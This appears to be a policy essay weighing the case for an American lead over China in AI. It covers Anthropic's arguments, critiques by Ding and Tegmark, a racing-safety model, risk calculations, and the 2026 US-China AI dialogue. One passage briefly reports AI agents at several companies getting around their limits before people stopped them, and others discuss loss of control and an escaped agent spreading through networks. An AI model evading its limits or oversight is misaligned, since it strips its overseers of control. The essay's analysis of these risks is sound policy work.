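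Companies often shorten all this to a phrase such as "democratic AI". In 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that American AI built on "democratic principles" should prevail over China's "autocratic, authoritarian AI", Transformer reported. The phrase makes it sound as if a product is democratic because its developer is based in a democracy. OpenAI is based in one, but its models will be used in ways that protect people's rights only if the governments and companies using them protect those rights, and voters have had little say in how OpenAI develops them. Anthropic writes of "democracies" leading, yet every leading developer in its favourable scenario is American.

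### How much power AI would give, and for how long

Anthropic's main example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that finds weaknesses in software. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The company also expects a lead to grow by itself, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors.

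Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes much of this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military capability into use "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity changed armies mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than impressive weapons. He expects AI to be similarly slow because organisations have to change how they work. Even a team of three OpenAI engineers who had AI write all of a product's code spent their Fridays, for a time, cleaning up its bad output.

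Ding also doubts that China would put equally good models to use faster than the United States would. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

Ding is less convincing when he mocks Anthropic for moving its date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. Anthropic wrote that such systems would have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. His history is also better evidence about how fast armies adopt a technology than about how fast AI could improve, because electricity could not speed up its own development. Ding accepts that AI might differ if it can do so, but he gives this possibility little space.

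The answer probably depends on how AI is used. A government could benefit quickly from a hacking tool, which needs no new factories or training for thousands of soldiers. But the advantage wouldn't last, since victims can repair their software, often with similar tools, and competitors can catch up. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because the controls give China time and a reason to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict.

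### Tegmark's objection that nobody would be in control

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's entente proposal in an October 2024 essay. He called the competition to build AI that exceeds human abilities a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but Tegmark argued that if nobody knows how to control such a system, both sides lose no matter which country builds it first. He wanted countries to compete over AI tools that people can control.

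People who want a democratic lead usually argue that it would allow more time to solve the problem of control, which few of them claim developers have already solved. Anthropic writes that being 12 to 24 months ahead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for frontier systems. This argument works only if control is difficult but possible, because the extra months would be useless if it were impossible and unnecessary for this purpose if it were easy.

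In 2026, AI agents got around their limits at several companies. These incidents don't settle the matter, because people noticed and stopped the agents, and none of them was far more capable than its developers.

Alexandr Wang publicly supported the race and later voiced the same doubt as Tegmark. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". On November 22, 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wanted researchers to leave their "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy, VOA reported, but he didn't call for a halt.

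### A democracy with that much power

Anthropic's best reason for fearing an authoritarian lead also applies to democracies. Dictators have always needed police officers, soldiers and informers, some of whom can refuse orders, and Anthropic warns that AI could remove this limit on repression. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need many of the same people, and AI could replace them too. If the president no longer needed officials who might obey a court, the court's rulings would not protect anyone.

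V-Dem's measures of the limits on the American president fell far enough in 2025 to make this concern realistic. Anthropic's paper *2028* makes three policy recommendations: tighter chip controls, action against the copying of American models, and support for American AI exports. None of them would limit what an American government could do with its lead.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. Anthropic took a similar position when it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company and signed an agreement with OpenAI, so a developer can't enforce Amodei's principle alone.

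It is still reasonable to prefer that the United States lead rather than China. A democracy might lose its freedoms after gaining such power, but China's government would start with hardly any independent limits. Because an American lead only offers better odds, the American government has a reason to accept legal limits on its own use of AI while others can still impose them.

Most of the world's people are neither American nor Chinese and have little say over what either country does with AI. Anthropic wants other countries to rely on American chips and models, partly so that Chinese ones don't become established there. That would leave those countries with one main supplier, the United States, whose government cut off foreigners' access to two models in June. Competition between the United States and China gives other countries some bargaining power, but they also share the risk if either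 one loses control of its AI.

Xi has tried to appeal to these countries. He said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A Kenyan hospital that downloads an open Chinese model doesn't depend on Washington or Beijing to keep it running. But the offer is little evidence of how China would treat foreigners if it were far ahead in AI, and people in Taiwan or Japan have more reason than most to fear how it would treat them.

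Ding doubts that a strong Chinese AI industry would spread authoritarian rule abroad. He compares the idea to the American belief that the internet would spread democracy, which it did not do in China, Russia or Iran. The research on Huawei's exports gives him some support, since it found more digital repression only in countries that were already autocracies. He also points out that companies mix American and Chinese technology. Perplexity, an American AI search company, let subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI.

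### How secure the lead is

The United States and its allies have a large advantage over China in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributes the much smaller gap between American and Chinese models to two loopholes. Chinese companies use American chips that are smuggled in or located in data centres abroad. They also train their models on the outputs of American ones, often through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks closing both loopholes could secure a lead of one to two years.

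The government has since begun to close one of them. In mid-November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The department still allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few orders had come in.

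Opponents of regulation often argue that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Scott Alexander, an American blogger, takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously and also wants the United States to stay ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated the cost of bills such as those in California and New York. Two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a large company, about a thousandth of his lowest estimate for the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of the training cost, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

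He estimates that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, a company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best can still train one about 9.8 times larger. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips freely would reduce the American advantage to about twofold. Some safety rules could also help the United States. For example, a rule that makes companies protect their model weights against theft also protects the weights from Chinese spies.

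Alexander's conclusion seems right for testing and disclosure, even if his cost estimates are several times too low, but it doesn't extend to long pauses. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. If the American lead was about eight months, as CAISI estimated in April, a two-week pause in all US frontier work would use up about 6% of it. The US could do that once or twice and keep most of its lead, but a six-month pause would use up most of it.

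### What a race does to safety

Anthropic argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because companies and governments under pressure from a close rival will skip precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team chooses how careful to be. More care lowers the chance of disaster but also slows the team down, and only the first team to finish builds the AI. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's choice follows a simple formula:

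safety = lead ÷ enmity

Safety is the chance that the leader's AI doesn't cause a disaster. The lead is a fraction of what a team would give up to make its AI completely safe. Enmity measures how bad it would be for a team if its rival built a safe AI first, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader in the model has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would have a reason to cut corners on safety and overtake it. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the chance to 60%. The model therefore supports Anthropic's view that a large lead is safer, but it also suggests that describing the rival as a mortal threat could make disaster more likely by increasing enmity.

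Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and he cites the same paper. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams to a race, not the size of a lead. A better objection is that the United States has several frontier developers at similar levels of capability. A two-year American lead over China wouldn't put Anthropic two years ahead of OpenAI or Google, and the three companies could keep racing each other for customers.

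Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, and several co-authors have studied how American companies promoted the idea of a race with China. One of the co-authors, drawing on that work in an article for Transformer, reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build AI with general human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 policy proposals, including when it argued for weaker copyright limits on training data.

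A company's interest in the case for a democratic lead doesn't make that case false. But it can't settle which chip policy is right, because companies have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic argues that America wins by keeping chips from China, while Nvidia argues that it wins by selling its technology to the world.

The researchers also question whether China is in the race that Americans describe. China's main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would probably require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the government could change its priorities after seeing American results.

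Exaggerating an AI race can also help cause one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, whose first line said the United States was racing for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

### When racing would be worth the risk

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much risk someone who accepts most of the premises should tolerate.

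Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if a democracy leads and people keep control of AI, 0.5 if an authoritarian state leads and people keep control, and 0 if people lose control. Suppose also that a democracy has an 80% chance of leading and that the risk of losing control is 10% whoever leads. The expected value is then 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.81.

Suppose that racing raises the chance of a democratic lead to 90%. If nobody lost control, the expected value would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Racing is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control, multiplied by 0.95, is more than 0.81. The risk of losing control must therefore stay below 14.7%, so racing can add at most about 4.7 percentage points to it.

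| Value of an authoritarian outcome | Expected value without racing | Highest acceptable risk of losing control | Most that racing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 0.72 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 14.7% | 4.7 points |
| 0.8 | 0.864 | 11.8% | 1.8 points |

The limit depends heavily on the value a person assigns to an authoritarian outcome. Someone in a country that expects similar treatment from Washington and Beijing might choose 0.8 and accept very little extra risk, while a Uyghur exile might choose 0, or a negative number, and accept much more.

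The limit on how much added risk from racing is acceptable also depends on other assumptions. If racing raised the chance of a democratic lead by only 2 points instead of 10, the limit would be about 1 point. If there were a one in five chance that the leading democracy would itself become authoritarian, the limit would fall from 4.7 points to 4.2. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. But even if the risk were 20% under an authoritarian lead and 10% under a democratic one, the limit would be only 5.3 points.

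Nobody can measure these risks to within a few percentage points, so the calculation is too imprecise to settle whether to race. It is more useful for comparing policies. Releasing a model before testing it might gain a few weeks and add a lot of risk. Protecting model weights from theft helps preserve the lead and probably lowers the risk. Stopping chip smuggling slows China without requiring American developers to be less careful, though it may make an agreement harder to reach.

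### Agreement between rivals

The United States and China could also agree to limit the most dangerous work, the kind of option Altman said didn't exist. If both governments believed, as Tegmark does, that the winner would lose control of the system, neither would gain by cheating. If they expect the winner to stay in control, each has a reason to cheat, and an agreement would need inspections or some other way to check how each side uses its chips.

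Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they will go best while the United States is far ahead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if checking an agreement depended on technology built into the chips. Cold War history doesn't clearly support either view. The United States signed the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests when it had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the two were close to parity.

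The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Biden was president. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

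Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the United States wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that China's public summary didn't mention these topics, and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Without agreed definitions, one government could mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

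Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that none of the written statements from the meeting included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the countries should keep AI under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, so it is unclear whether a human would have to approve every drone strike or only a whole campaign.

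It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the Shenzhen meeting. Two days before that meeting, the governments hadn't announced a date for the round. At the same summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

Earlier channels between the United States and China have a mixed record. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful, citing a long-running arrangement for military safety at sea. Emergency lines have been less reliable. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan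 in 2001. One military phone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long if an AI agent is spreading through computer networks.

The dialogue doesn't yet limit what either country can build. It could still lower what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, if each government learns that the other takes the danger seriously. Whether the dialogue survives may depend on wider relations between the two countries. In late November the United States proposed new tariffs of up to 20% on Chinese goods, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026), and the two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.
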